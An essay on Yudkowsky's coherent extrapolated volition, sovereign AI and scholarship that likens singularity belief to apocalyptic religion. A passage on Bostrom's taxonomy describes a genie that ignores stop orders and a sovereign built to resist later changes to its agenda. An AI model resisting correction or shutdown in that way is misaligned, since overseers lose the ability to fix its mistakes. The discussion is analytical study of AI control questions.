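# The charge that coherent extrapolated volition and sovereign AI amount to building a god

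## What coherent extrapolated volition and sovereign AI are, and what the charge says

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what an extremely powerful artificial intelligence should do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that such an AI should carry out the wishes people would share if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wish they were. A sovereign AI is one that acts on its own judgment across the whole world for broad, long-term aims. Critics of these ideas, and of the wider expectation that AI will soon surpass human beings, have accused their proponents of building a god, or of practising a religion without admitting it. Yudkowsky anticipated the comparison, and counts it an advantage of his scheme that humanity never hands its destiny to "an external god".

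### Superintelligence, the singularity and Friendly AI

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. The usual argument that one could appear suddenly goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that a machine good enough at designing machines could design a better one, which could then do the same.

The singularity is the predicted point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to foresee or follow. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the term in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He expected the technology to create superhuman intelligence to exist within thirty years, and the human era to end shortly afterwards.

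Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence whose builders have given it goals that are good for humanity and stay good as it improves itself. He divides the work of building one into three problems. The builders must keep the machine's goal fixed while it rewrites its own code, which he thinks is relatively straightforward in theory. They must choose something nice for it to do. They must also specify the goal so that a machine pursuing it does not accidentally wipe out humanity, which he calls the hard part. For example, an AI that has learned to make people smile might satisfy its goal by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

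CEV is an answer only to the question of what to choose. Yudkowsky compares it to explaining why you want to fly to London, rather than explaining a Boeing 747. The 2004 paper does not include the engineering.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible superintelligent machines into four types, according to how people might keep them safe. An oracle only answers questions, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic. Its builders can confine it so that it affects the world only through its answers. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world. A tool is software that pursues no goals of its own, like a flight control system, though Bostrom doubts that a superintelligent tool could remain one, because its internal search processes might come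 to behave like an agent.

The types are not sharply distinct. A sovereign could have the final goal of doing whatever its makers would have commanded if they had built a genie, and it would then behave much like a genie. The genie's "stop" button is also less useful than it seems. Bostrom points out that if carrying out the present command has become the genie's final goal, it will ignore an order to stop.

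Unlike the makers of the other types, a sovereign's makers can neither box it nor restrict it to modest ambitions. They depend entirely on having given it the right motives. Judged on that alone, it would be the most dangerous of the four. But Bostrom also sees a danger in oracles and genies, because whoever operates one gains enormous power. A sovereign's designers could arrange that no person or group has special influence over the outcome, and that the machine resists any later attempt to alter its agenda. This would protect against a dictator, but it would also stop everyone else from changing the agenda, including people who have noticed a mistake.

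*Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, classifies types of AI by how far the machine acts on its own preferences and how much continuing say people have in what it does. By that test, an AI that does an office job without supervision is a sovereign. Nobody accuses its makers of building a god, so "sovereign" here covers only machines that act on the scale of the world.

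In policy writing, "sovereign AI" now refers instead to a country's control over the computing capacity, data and models it relies on. The sovereign in this sense is the state, which owns the AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) describes governments using the word for anything from a wholly domestic industry to some regulatory leverage over foreign suppliers. Britain has a Sovereign AI Unit backed by £500 million. Tabassi's *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026) describes the worry in this debate as dependence on a small number of firms and jurisdictions.

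### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces the idea of volition with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's *decision* is box A, but his *volition* is box B, because he wants the diamond and would have asked for box B if he had known where it was. A helper who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A does what he asked without helping him.

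The example establishes what Fred wants but not what the helper may do about it. Yudkowsky lists a wide range of possibilities: advise Fred to ask for box B, let him look inside, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, destroy box A with a flamethrower, or let him choose wrongly so that he takes more care next time. Some of these treat Fred as a person who makes his own choices and others manage him, though all take his volition seriously.

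Yudkowsky thinks a person helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision, because people guess badly at one another's deeper wishes and are too eager to interfere for other people's good. Yudkowsky does not extend this rule to very powerful machines. He thinks giving Fred a genie that warns him about a deadly wish, then grants it when he insists, would be hard to distinguish from murder. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* likewise finds the moral of the old genie stories in the gap between what people wish for and what they mean.

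The boxes are an easy case because Fred lacks only one fact. Suppose instead that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and he has to decide what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. He would need years of schooling, new skills, and answers to moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. He could turn out in several different ways, with different answers, and the Fred of today might not recognise himself in any of them. Still, some of his present wishes bear on the question. He would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he does not know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

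Yudkowsky uses the term *dynamic* for the procedure that would lead from Fred as he is to what he would want. It takes a readout or a model of Fred's mind, adds whatever else the AI knows (where the diamond is, for instance), and produces an estimate of his volition. Yudkowsky describes the steps in between as "something complicated". He adds that the label doesn't guarantee anything about what the process does, because a programmer could give the same name to one that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves.

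### From one person's volition to humanity's

CEV applies this kind of dynamic to all of humankind. Yudkowsky defines CEV through a string of conditions, which he calls poetic and then explains phrase by phrase.

"Knew more" covers the diamond case, in which the AI corrects the false beliefs behind a wish. "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see and prefer a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.

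The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that people would disown. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says someone has to stop Steve from hurting others. His real motive is hatred of Steve, and the explanation is a rationalisation. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if he felt less hatred, his plan would horrify him. So killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, even though he has decided to do it. This example goes well beyond the diamond one because the AI ranks some parts of Fred above others. Yudkowsky's defence is that the ranking is Fred's own.

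"Had grown up farther together" means that the AI has to model how people would argue with and influence one another, including the social forces that make them kinder, rather than how each person would mature alone. Two further phrases require that people's volitions include only the desires they would want included, and that the procedure be able to rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

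In principle, the AI would approximate an experiment on every living mind, in which each person gains the knowledge they lack, thinks for a year, grows up for another fifty, and then gives an opinion. Yudkowsky expects something coarser in practice. Without predicting any single person in detail, the AI might report 99 per cent confidence that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 per cent of humanity agreeing on some proposition. His later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* reduces the improvements made to each person to more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and greater self-knowledge with some added self-control.

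### Spread, muddle, distance and coherence

Extrapolations can fail, and Yudkowsky proposes three admittedly ad hoc measures of how badly.

*Spread* is unpredictability. There may be a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and the AI has no way to find out whether you will. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. At a short distance, you would agree as soon as you heard the explanation. At a medium distance, the wish would seem obvious, but only after long education and argument. At a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

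*Coherence* is strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions that are neither muddled nor spread on the point in question, with no strong disagreement. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a mild, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Where there is no coherence, the AI is supposed to leave things alone. In Yudkowsky's later account, for example, nearly everyone would want the AI to prevent a paperclip-making machine from consuming them, but people might never agree about pizza toppings, so the AI should stop the machine and leave the choice of toppings alone.

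The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that humanity's remote future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons no one can now understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should set the problem aside and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down, rather than guess.

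On this description, CEV would be a cautious power, much quicker to say no than yes. But the basis for that caution is weaker than it first appears, because Yudkowsky changes his mind about the rules on coherence and influence later in the same paper. He writes that he had confused a good starting procedure with a pleasant world to live in, and that the rules belong to the pleasant world. The starting procedure might include them too, but only if they did not make it too hard for a strong agreement to rewrite everything. So a critic cannot use the cheesecake example to judge how restrained the machine would be in its first days.

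### The initial dynamic

By the end of the paper, CEV is only an *initial dynamic*, the first procedure that the programmers install to work out what humanity wants. It is meant to determine what code humanity would want to run, and may then replace itself. The replacement might be a better method of extrapolating volitions, or some other arrangement with no Friendly AI in it. Yudkowsky lists a god among the things that humanity might choose through CEV. He writes that humanity's will, once the machine has a fair approximation of it, can produce "its own superintelligence, optimization process, legislative procedure, god, or constitution".

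The reason for all this indirectness is that Yudkowsky does not trust programmers, himself among them, to write down what is good. He puts the point with a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how desirable they are. Suppose, as a simplification, that what human beings care about were a sum of many separate drives:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

A team that gave its AI ten commandments would at best install rough copies, V₁ to V₁₀, of ten of these terms. Wherever a copy differed from the original, the AI would act against what people want, and it would ignore the terms from U₁₁ to U₂₄₅. The result might be a machine that keeps everyone from harm but leaves them no liberty. In the later account, Yudkowsky makes the same argument with the ancient Greeks, who would have programmed an AI to value glorious death in battle. We have no reason to think our generation is the first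 to get everything right.

The same caution explains why the initial dynamic combines everyone's volitions instead of granting each person's wish separately. A collective procedure could later be changed to let individuals go their separate ways, but an individual one could never revise the rules for how individuals affect each other, so any error the programmers made in those rules would be permanent. Yudkowsky accepts that under the collective approach, the extrapolated will of a majority might override a minority. He also considers having a "Last Judge", a person who would review the predicted outcome and approve or stop it before it took effect.

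He guesses that in the world that might follow, the AI would set background rules, few enough for people to learn, and would not manage the details of anyone's life. He means rules in the sense of how nature appears to behave, not legal regulations. His example of a current background rule is that people age, weaken and die, and he would like it repealed. Passages like this one, more than anything about Fred, bring the word "god" to mind.

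### When the goal and the machine come together

CEV is a goal and a sovereign is a kind of system, and either could exist without the other. An oracle could estimate humanity's extrapolated volition and report it to a parliament, which could then vote against it. A sovereign could pursue a different goal, such as making paperclips or serving the interests of a single government.

Yudkowsky's proposal combines CEV with sovereign AI. He uses "influence" to mean the acts the AI carries out in the service of coherent wishes, and he expects that the programmers will at some point start the AI irrevocably and then have no further special role. In his later account, he describes an agent with an autonomous, open-ended mission, and partly for that reason advises against CEV as the goal of anyone's first AI. Bostrom starts from the sovereign and suggests that it could pursue something abstract, such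 as whatever is fairest and morally right, without anybody knowing beforehand what that would turn out to be.

The charge has most force against a sovereign AI that pursues CEV. Such an AI would have power that nobody could match, together with a claim to act on people's own true wishes, including some they would deny having. An oracle that knew humanity's deepest wishes would only be an adviser, and a sovereign that made paperclips would be a disaster, but nobody would regard it as a moral authority.

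### What "building a god" can mean

The accusation comes from several sources. Religion News Service's *Building God, Fearing Doom* reports "a theology of sorts" developing in Silicon Valley. In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein, who trained as secular humanist clergy, finds deities, moral codes and threats of damnation there. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) points to the creed-like "we believe" in a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Another essay in The Immanent Frame calls the singularity "an apocalyptic fantasy about a messianic robot God".

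These writers are criticizing the AI industry, or the singularity in general. CEV is a narrower idea, and a remark that is fair about an investor's manifesto may not apply to it. "Building a god" also combines at least seven claims, some of which could be true while others are false. For example, a belief with religious roots may be well supported, and engineers with no religious feeling could build a machine that leaves its subjects nobody to appeal to.

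- The belief in a coming superintelligence has religious origins. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?*, was reminded of early Christianity, with God slid out and laws of science slid in. If he is right, that would help to explain the shape of the belief and its appeal to the people in New Savanna's *Building a machine God* (2026), an extract from a New York Times report, who turned from traditional religion to technology. Whether the prediction is true would remain an open question.

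- Believers hold it on faith. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) passes on an OpenAI researcher's remark about developers who expect human-level AI to bring about a rapture, "literally". If this is so, their confidence runs ahead of their evidence, and outsiders have no reason to share it until someone offers them better grounds.

- The machine would have God's attributes, which in classical theism are chiefly unlimited knowledge, unlimited power and perfect goodness. Mind Matters (2024), writing from a religious standpoint, says that enthusiasts expect it to be all-knowing and perhaps omnipresent. The truth of this would make a long record of argument about such a being, for instance about how anyone could check that it is good, apply to a piece of engineering.

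- It would take God's place as moral judge. People would then have handed over the work of deciding what is right, and would be treating the machine's verdict as a reason in itself.

- It would rule without consent. In that case it would wrong the people under it even if it ruled well, and no improvement in its goals would put that right.

- Nobody could appeal against it. An external appeal is a way to contest a decision before someone other than the system that made it, with power to overturn it. Without one, a mistake in the design or in the extrapolation could last as long as the machine did.

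- Making it is idolatry. Critics usually stop somewhat short of this: Cal Newport, in *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, writes of hubris and a new Tower of Babel, which is a complaint about overreaching, whereas idolatry means giving to a made thing the worship or trust that belongs to God. For those who accept that premise, the project would be wrong even if the machine worked perfectly and every person on Earth had agreed to it.

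## Scholarship on AI as an apocalyptic religion

Most academic work on the religious origins of belief in superintelligence starts from the work of Robert Geraci. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2008) compared popular science books about robots and AI with the beliefs of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic movements. Members of those movements expected God to defeat the evil that makes good people suffer and to set up a new kingdom without it. Geraci identifies three main features of such beliefs. Believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect humans to be transformed so that they live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in the robotics books, presented with the authority of science, and calls the combination Apocalyptic AI.

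### Moravec, Kurzweil and the evidence

Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) names four principal texts: *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

The thesis fits these books well. In the ancient texts, evil and sin keep people from the life they ought to have, while in Moravec and Kurzweil the obstacle is the body. People learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades, and Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of a person's death. The new world begins with machines giving people a comfortable life something like the Garden of Eden. Human minds then move into cyberspace, and finally intelligence spreads outwards and turns the cosmos into one enormous thinking computer.

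The upload is the counterpart of the purified body. It is a copy, running on a machine, of the pattern in someone's brain. Uploaded minds would have robot bodies at first and later only virtual ones. Moravec and Kurzweil think a person is the pattern rather than the flesh, so they consider the copy as good as the original. They also expect powerful enough computers could bring back the dead by simulating them.

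Kurzweil's timetable also has a parallel in the belief of ancient apocalyptic writers that God had settled the course of events in advance. Kurzweil relies on a "Law of Accelerating Returns", according to which orderly systems, including human culture, grow exponentially. He treats Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip, as one instance of it.

Geraci also looked for the belief among people who build robots. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. Many of the older staff had read *Mind Children*, though, and quite a few graduate students knew the ideas from science fiction. In a survey he promoted on a robotics website and elsewhere, 30 per cent of the robotics enthusiasts who responded had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book.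 The respondents were self-selected, and reading a book does not mean believing it, so the figure measures familiarity rather than belief. Geraci says the religious promises have no bearing on the details of robotics research.

Geraci finds more influence outside the laboratory. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology bill. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on the first graduate programme at Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found on a NASA site in California. Almost all the authors Geraci discusses reject the God of Jews and Christians, but in his view themes of salvation give their books "cultural authority", which wins them a hearing with the public, companies and the governments that pay for research.

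Geraci uses Japan as a comparison. Shinto practitioners find spiritual power in trees, rocks and manufactured things, and when Japanese factories first installed robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Geraci concludes that a society's religious surroundings affect how it receives robots, and that Apocalyptic AI is only one possible way to combine religion and robotics.

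The comparison is suggestive, but Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and two countries are too few to isolate the effect of religion. Geraci also concedes that nobody could have predicted the wish to upload minds by studying ancient Christianity, so the line of descent is visible only in hindsight. Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, reports a rival explanation from Gregory Jordan, a supporter of transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds through technology. Jordan thinks that transhumanism resembles religion because both grow out of the same human ambitions and longings. If he is right, Moravec could have come to resent death without the influence of the Book of Revelation.

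### The rapture and the secularist faith

Kurzweil's American readers are more likely to know modern evangelical prophecy than ancient apocalypses. In *The Singularity and the Rapture*, the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner (2012) therefore compared Kurzweil with popular Christian authors, especially Hal Lindsey, who published *The Late Great Planet Earth* in 1970. Lindsey thought the end could come within about forty years of the founding of Israel in 1948. He expected Jesus to take believers up into the air in the rapture. Seven years of tribulation would follow, then a thousand years of Christ's rule on earth. Christ would then take apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassemble them as a new heaven and earth.

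Kurzweil's sequence runs from uploading through the singularity to a universe saturated with intelligence. He also considers a stage in which a civilisation makes a new universe and leaves this one, which reminded Cole-Turner of the rapture. Both men expect the changes to begin within a generation and to come in distinct stages that people can know in advance.

Lindsey and Kurzweil differ on what humans contribute. In Lindsey's scheme, people do almost nothing to bring about the end, and technology makes matters worse. In Kurzweil's, technology produces the singularity. Cole-Turner warns against making too much of this difference, because in Kurzweil's scheme superhuman intelligence does the rest once it exists. He also points out that Lindsey's God is there from the beginning, whereas Kurzweil's godlike intelligence comes into being only through the process.

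Summaries can exaggerate resemblances like these. Tirosh-Samuelson, summarising Cole-Turner's article, describes evangelicals as optimists about technology who look forward to eternal life without a body. In the article, however, Lindsey distrusts most technology except medicine, promises believers "a glorious new body", and says explicitly that they will not wander about as disembodied spirits.

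Tirosh-Samuelson argues that transhumanism is a "secularist faith", which restates religious themes in secular terms and credits technology with the power to save. She considers the effort to enhance people in the present straightforwardly secular, but finds the hope of immortality in cyberspace full of religious themes, with evolution in the place of God. She admits that whether any of this counts as religious depends on how one defines religion. Her argument is mostly that transhumanism functions like a religion, with authoritative texts and leaders, an account of where history is going, and a wish for new adherents. It differs from traditional religions chiefly in its methods, relying on technology instead of prayer, ritual and moral discipline.

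Geraci also uses a broad definition, borrowed from the historian David Chidester, for whom religion is the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Definitions this broad cover a lot. Tirosh-Samuelson herself finds that communism had much in common with the ideas of Julian Huxley, the biologist who gave transhumanism its name. Calling transhumanism a religion on such grounds means that it gives its members meaning and direction. It does not imply that they worship anything or hold their beliefs without evidence.

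Novelists have treated the same material with more irony. Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, examines stories in which humanity leaves behind its bodies, prejudices and superstitions at the singularity. In some of them religion survives as a vestige, which the novelists parody to warn readers about dangers they still face. Her main example is *The Rapture of the Nerds* by Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross, whose title is a common joke about the singularity. These novelists imagine a future that has outgrown religion, whereas Geraci considers the expectation of that future religious. He adds that Stross has written about domineering machines that use uploaded minds as currency, and that even such unfriendly stories make uploading familiar to readers. That would fit what the graduate students at Carnegie Mellon told him.

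Other work goes further back than Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh begins with Greek myths in *Artificial Religion*, his account of how religious traditions and stories shape present hopes and fears about AI. In *Religion among Robots*, Geraci (2024) goes back to the moving and speaking statues of Egyptian temples and to the golem, a human figure that some rabbis were said to have made from clay and brought to life. In his view, people told the golem stories to establish the rabbis' sacred power. This inheritance differs from the apocalyptic one because it concerns the prestige of making a living thing, which a person could want without expecting the world to end.

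### The three features and Friendly AI

Yudkowsky is not on Geraci's list of Apocalyptic AI authors, and his 2004 paper on CEV fits the three features much less well than Moravec's and Kurzweil's books do.

Yudkowsky's work partly shares the alienation from the world found in apocalyptic religion. Like Moravec, he objects to the fact that people age, weaken and die, and he would like to change it. In 2000 he wrote that he was working to "save everyone, heal the planet, solve all the problems of the world". But many people hate death and disease, and opposing them does not make a cancer charity apocalyptic. Ancient apocalyptic writers went further and thought the present order so corrupt that only God could put it right. CEV, by contrast, starts from the wishes of people living now. Yudkowsky does assume that people are dissatisfied with themselves, but the standard they fall short of is their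 own, and he does not treat the body as the obstacle to meeting it.

Yudkowsky also hopes for a new world, but he does not give the description of it that normally accompanies such hope. Lindsey told his readers that animals would lose their ferocity, and Kurzweil estimates the computing power of a universe saturated with intelligence. Yudkowsky guesses at a few background rules and leaves the rest to the initial dynamic, which might even produce a world with no Friendly AI in it.

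CEV lacks the third feature, because nothing in it requires people to acquire new bodies. The improved Fred, who knows more and thinks faster, is a prediction inside the AI, and the actual Fred can stay as he is. Humanity might choose or reject uploading through CEV. Moravec leaves much less room for refusal, writing that other minds may routinely consume "humans who dally too long on slow Earth".

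Geraci's 2010 book, which Cole-Turner quotes, adds a dualistic view of the world to his earlier list. Moravec's view is dualistic in that he prizes the mind and treats the body as a hindrance to it. Yudkowsky sharply divides outcomes into one in which the AI has good goals and one in which it does not. The AI in the bad outcome is not wicked, though, since it could make paperclips out of people without any hostility toward them.

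The greatest difference, which is not on the list, is over whether a happy ending is assured. Moravec and Kurzweil are nearly certain of one, and Kurzweil points out that his trends have continued through wars, plagues and depressions. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to destroy humanity unless somebody first solves a hard engineering problem, and in his view no law of history guarantees that anyone will.

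In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, the sociologist James Hughes (2012) links belief in the singularity to religious millennialism, the expectation that a radically better life on earth will soon begin. He argues that Enlightenment thinkers took over religious hopes for better bodies and a better society, and proposed to fulfil them through science. Most believers in the singularity, he says, resemble religious millennialists in thinking that the great change will come whatever people do. The exception is the Friendly AI project, in which a small group of computer scientists could determine whether catastrophe or the millennium follows. Hughes calls Yudkowsky's institute the "messianic" version of the belief. He describes its work as a semi-monastic attempt to build "a literal deus ex machina" and considers it a form of magical thinking.

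"Messianic" describes CEV better than anything on Geraci's list, because it implies a rescuer with power over everyone. "Magical thinking" is a separate, weaker accusation. Yudkowsky leaves the engineering out of the 2004 paper, but he says so, and he calls specifying the goal safely the hard part. His plan may be hopeless, but acknowledging an unsolved problem is not magical thinking. Hughes was also a party to the quarrel. He belongs to the left wing of the transhumanist movement, and he recounts how libertarians and singularity believers campaigned in 2009 to push the left off the board of the movement's main association.

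He also quotes a Wikipedia list of differences between the singularity and the rapture, and presumes that a believer in the singularity wrote it. According to the list, humans cause the singularity, its outcome is uncertain and depends on what they do, insiders have no privileges, and nobody takes revenge on unbelievers. The list is a doubtful defence of the whole movement, because Kurzweil is not uncertain about the outcome and Hughes says most believers expect to be among the lucky few who merge with the superintelligence. It is nearly right as a description of CEV, since the procedure counts the wishes of every living person, whether or not they believed in it.

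### A doomsday without a promise

Recent critics have turned from the optimists to the people who warn of catastrophe, whom they often call doomers. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, fits AI to a six-stage pattern for prophecies of the end: a soiled world (the flawed human condition), a prophecy (AI will free us from it), a tribulation (people lose their jobs), a threat to humanity's survival (a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one that does not share human values), a supernatural rescue (by the AI researcher) and a utopia (an age of abundance). In the essay's comparison with the Book of Revelation, the superintelligence often takes the role of the Antichrist, who deceives people and gathers power before Christ defeats him.

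Thelot gets all six stages by combining the views of people who disagree. The flawed body and the digital paradise come mainly from optimists such as Kurzweil, and the threat to survival comes from Yudkowsky and others who share his fears. Critics also differ over who the saviour is, with Hughes choosing the machine and Thelot the researcher. Yudkowsky asks a great deal of researchers before the AI starts, but he distrusts their judgement and wants them to have no special say afterwards.

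A more serious problem with the comparison is the order of events. Thelot writes that in both stories the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise". That is true of Lindsey, whose tribulation leads into the thousand years of peace, but not of Yudkowsky, for whom disaster and the good outcome are alternatives. If the paperclip machine wins, nobody survives, and if CEV works, the catastrophe never happens.

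*Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought* describes a growing literature across several disciplines, with apocalypse "seemingly everywhere", and the word's meaning has broadened as a result. In Geraci's sense, a doomsday without a promise of salvation is not apocalyptic, because his second and third features are both hopes. Berliner Gazette's *Artificial Revelations between Enchantment and Enhancement* likewise observes that stories about the end usually come with a promise of rebirth. Thelot quotes a looser definition from the historian Frederic Baumgartner, who calls millennialism the belief in a coming transformation of society after which all things will be different. A prediction of human extinction would meet that definition, but so would a forecast of nuclear war.

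Cole-Turner comes closest to this subject when he discusses Vernor Vinge, who thought the coming superintelligence might or might not be benevolent. He calls Vinge's view the most obvious secular counterpart to Lindsey's, because in both a struggle or a power beyond human control decides the future, although Lindsey, unlike Vinge, is sure who will win.

CEV is a warning with a possible way out, and the Book of Jonah is a closer biblical model for that than Revelation. Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, the people change their ways, and God spares the city. Jonah is angry that his prophecy has failed, whereas Yudkowsky would presumably be very glad if his did. A prediction that AI will kill everyone, with no proposal for preventing it, would be apocalyptic only in the everyday sense.

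### What the scholars leave open

Most of these writers describe the beliefs without trying to refute them. Geraci says that he can "neither support nor reject" the old or new forms of immortal salvation and wishes only to describe them. In his earlier article, he wanted the religious claims in popular science to be open to public debate, whether or not the predictions were accurate. Cole-Turner writes that it remains to be seen whether the predictions will come true. Tirosh-Samuelson is less neutral, but she objects to the cost of the project of enhancing human beings, which she thinks takes money from better causes.

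The predictions also seemed less likely when most of this work appeared than they do now. In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity. According to Geraci, nearly all the contributors thought a computer equal to the human brain was at least centuries away. Few AI researchers would say so now. Geraci wrote in 2024 that human-level AI was still far off. That judgement already looks dated, but his account of the religious pattern never depended on it.

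In an earlier essay, *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, Hughes aimed to improve the assessment of risk. He thinks each type of millennialism has characteristic biases that lead people to overestimate a danger, underestimate it, or become fatalistic about it. Knowing these biases should help people separate a well-grounded estimate from its "psycho-cultural baggage". This could raise an estimate as well as lower it.

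In the Social Science Research Council's *Digital intervention*, J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen argue that talk of a robot god diverts public debate from other matters, such as the concentration of corporate power. They could be right about that even if the danger were real.

Two of the critics use the religious reading to discount the danger. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a post on an online forum, suggests that implicit religious narratives led the philosopher Toby Ord to overstate the risk from AI. Thelot concludes from the similarities that the warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy" and matter chiefly for the old, buried fears they reveal. Even if resembling a religious belief could make a warning less important, Thelot's argument would need the resemblance to hold on the points that matter for policy. The disaster Yudkowsky describes depends on what people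 build, so a government could do something about it, unlike a preordained tribulation.

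## The "rapture of the nerds" jibe and whether religious resemblance discredits a belief

The joke that the singularity is "the rapture of the nerds" is a shorter and much better-known version of Thelot's step from "this resembles an old prophecy" to "policy can ignore it." If the joke were a sound argument, no superintelligence would be coming, so nobody would need to decide what one should do or examine coherent extrapolated volition.

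### Where the phrase comes from

A character in *The Cassini Division* (1998), by the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod, dismisses the singularity as "the Rapture for nerds", as quoted in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*. A reviewer in the Los Angeles Review of Books calls the line "clearly dismissive and ironic".

People who quote the "rapture of the nerds" jibe tend to forget the plot of the novel that made it famous. Sullivan (2005) pointed out in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?* that the nerds in the novel turn out to be right. They get their Rapture, and they are conscious minds afterwards, not empty programs. The first of them go mad but their descendants recover, and the people who mock the prediction still have to deal with the result. The heroine attacks the descendants with comets, and Shalizi (1999), in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, could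 not decide whether she was humanity's saviour, history's biggest mass murderer, or both.

MacLeod may not have invented the phrase. The novelist Charles Stross recalled that MacLeod said he had picked it up elsewhere (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*). By then, believers were making a similar joke about themselves. Red Herring (1999) reported that the Extropians, an early transhumanist group, spoke of "the technorapture".

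Stross first complained about lazy fiction. Canavan (2008) quotes him as saying that the singularity had become "magic pixie dust", which writers could use to make anything happen. His friend Cory Doctorow was unsure what to make of the idea. In *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, an interview with Kurzweil, Doctorow found "all the trappings of spirituality" in a scheme where those who live right will see their flesh fall away. But his best question was technical, not religious. Kurzweil had suggested evolving a computer model of a brain by generating many variants and keeping the best, and Doctorow asked how a machine could tell which of a trillion variants was most like a conscious mind. Kurzweil admitted that his earlier book had used "a sleight of hand" on this point, and said that his next one dealt with the problem properly.

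Doctorow and Stross used the joke as the title of their 2012 novel, which Singler discusses. Doctorow described its attitude as "measured ambivalence", and Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater". Stross was blunter in *Dude you broke the future* (2018), where he wrote that "if it looks like a religion it's probably a religion" and that he saw little evidence of human-like, self-directed AI coming any time soon. He thought the tools people were actually getting were no more like human intelligence than a Boeing 737 is like a seagull. But the comparison doesn't rule out powerful AI, since a 737 flies much faster than a seagull and carries much more.

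### Smith's eight points

The writer Wesley Smith set out the comparison in full in *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common*. First Things published it on 20 May 2011, the day before the Christian broadcaster Harold Camping had predicted Judgment Day would begin. Smith noticed that people were laughing at Camping while major newspapers and magazines treated Kurzweil with respect.

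Smith listed eight similarities between the Rapture and the singularity. Both are expected at a specific moment, and both beliefs rest on faith as the Letter to the Hebrews defines it. Christians accept a religion, while believers in the singularity accept scientism, which he called a "quasi religion". Both groups expect the defeat of death, a new age, universal peace, a restored Eden and immortal bodies. As an example of the restored Eden, Smith cited a proposal he had heard from the transhumanist George Dvorsky to put the enhanced minds of animals into computers. He concluded that transhumanists who chuckled at Camping were open to the same ridicule.

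The last five likenesses describe what believers hope to get. They fit Kurzweil well but have no bearing on whether he will get it. A specific date makes a prediction better, because other people can find out if it was wrong. The remaining likeness is faith, for which Smith uses the definition in Hebrews, "the substance of things hoped for, the evidence of things not seen". By that standard, a doctor who hopes for good results from a vaccine trial has faith too.

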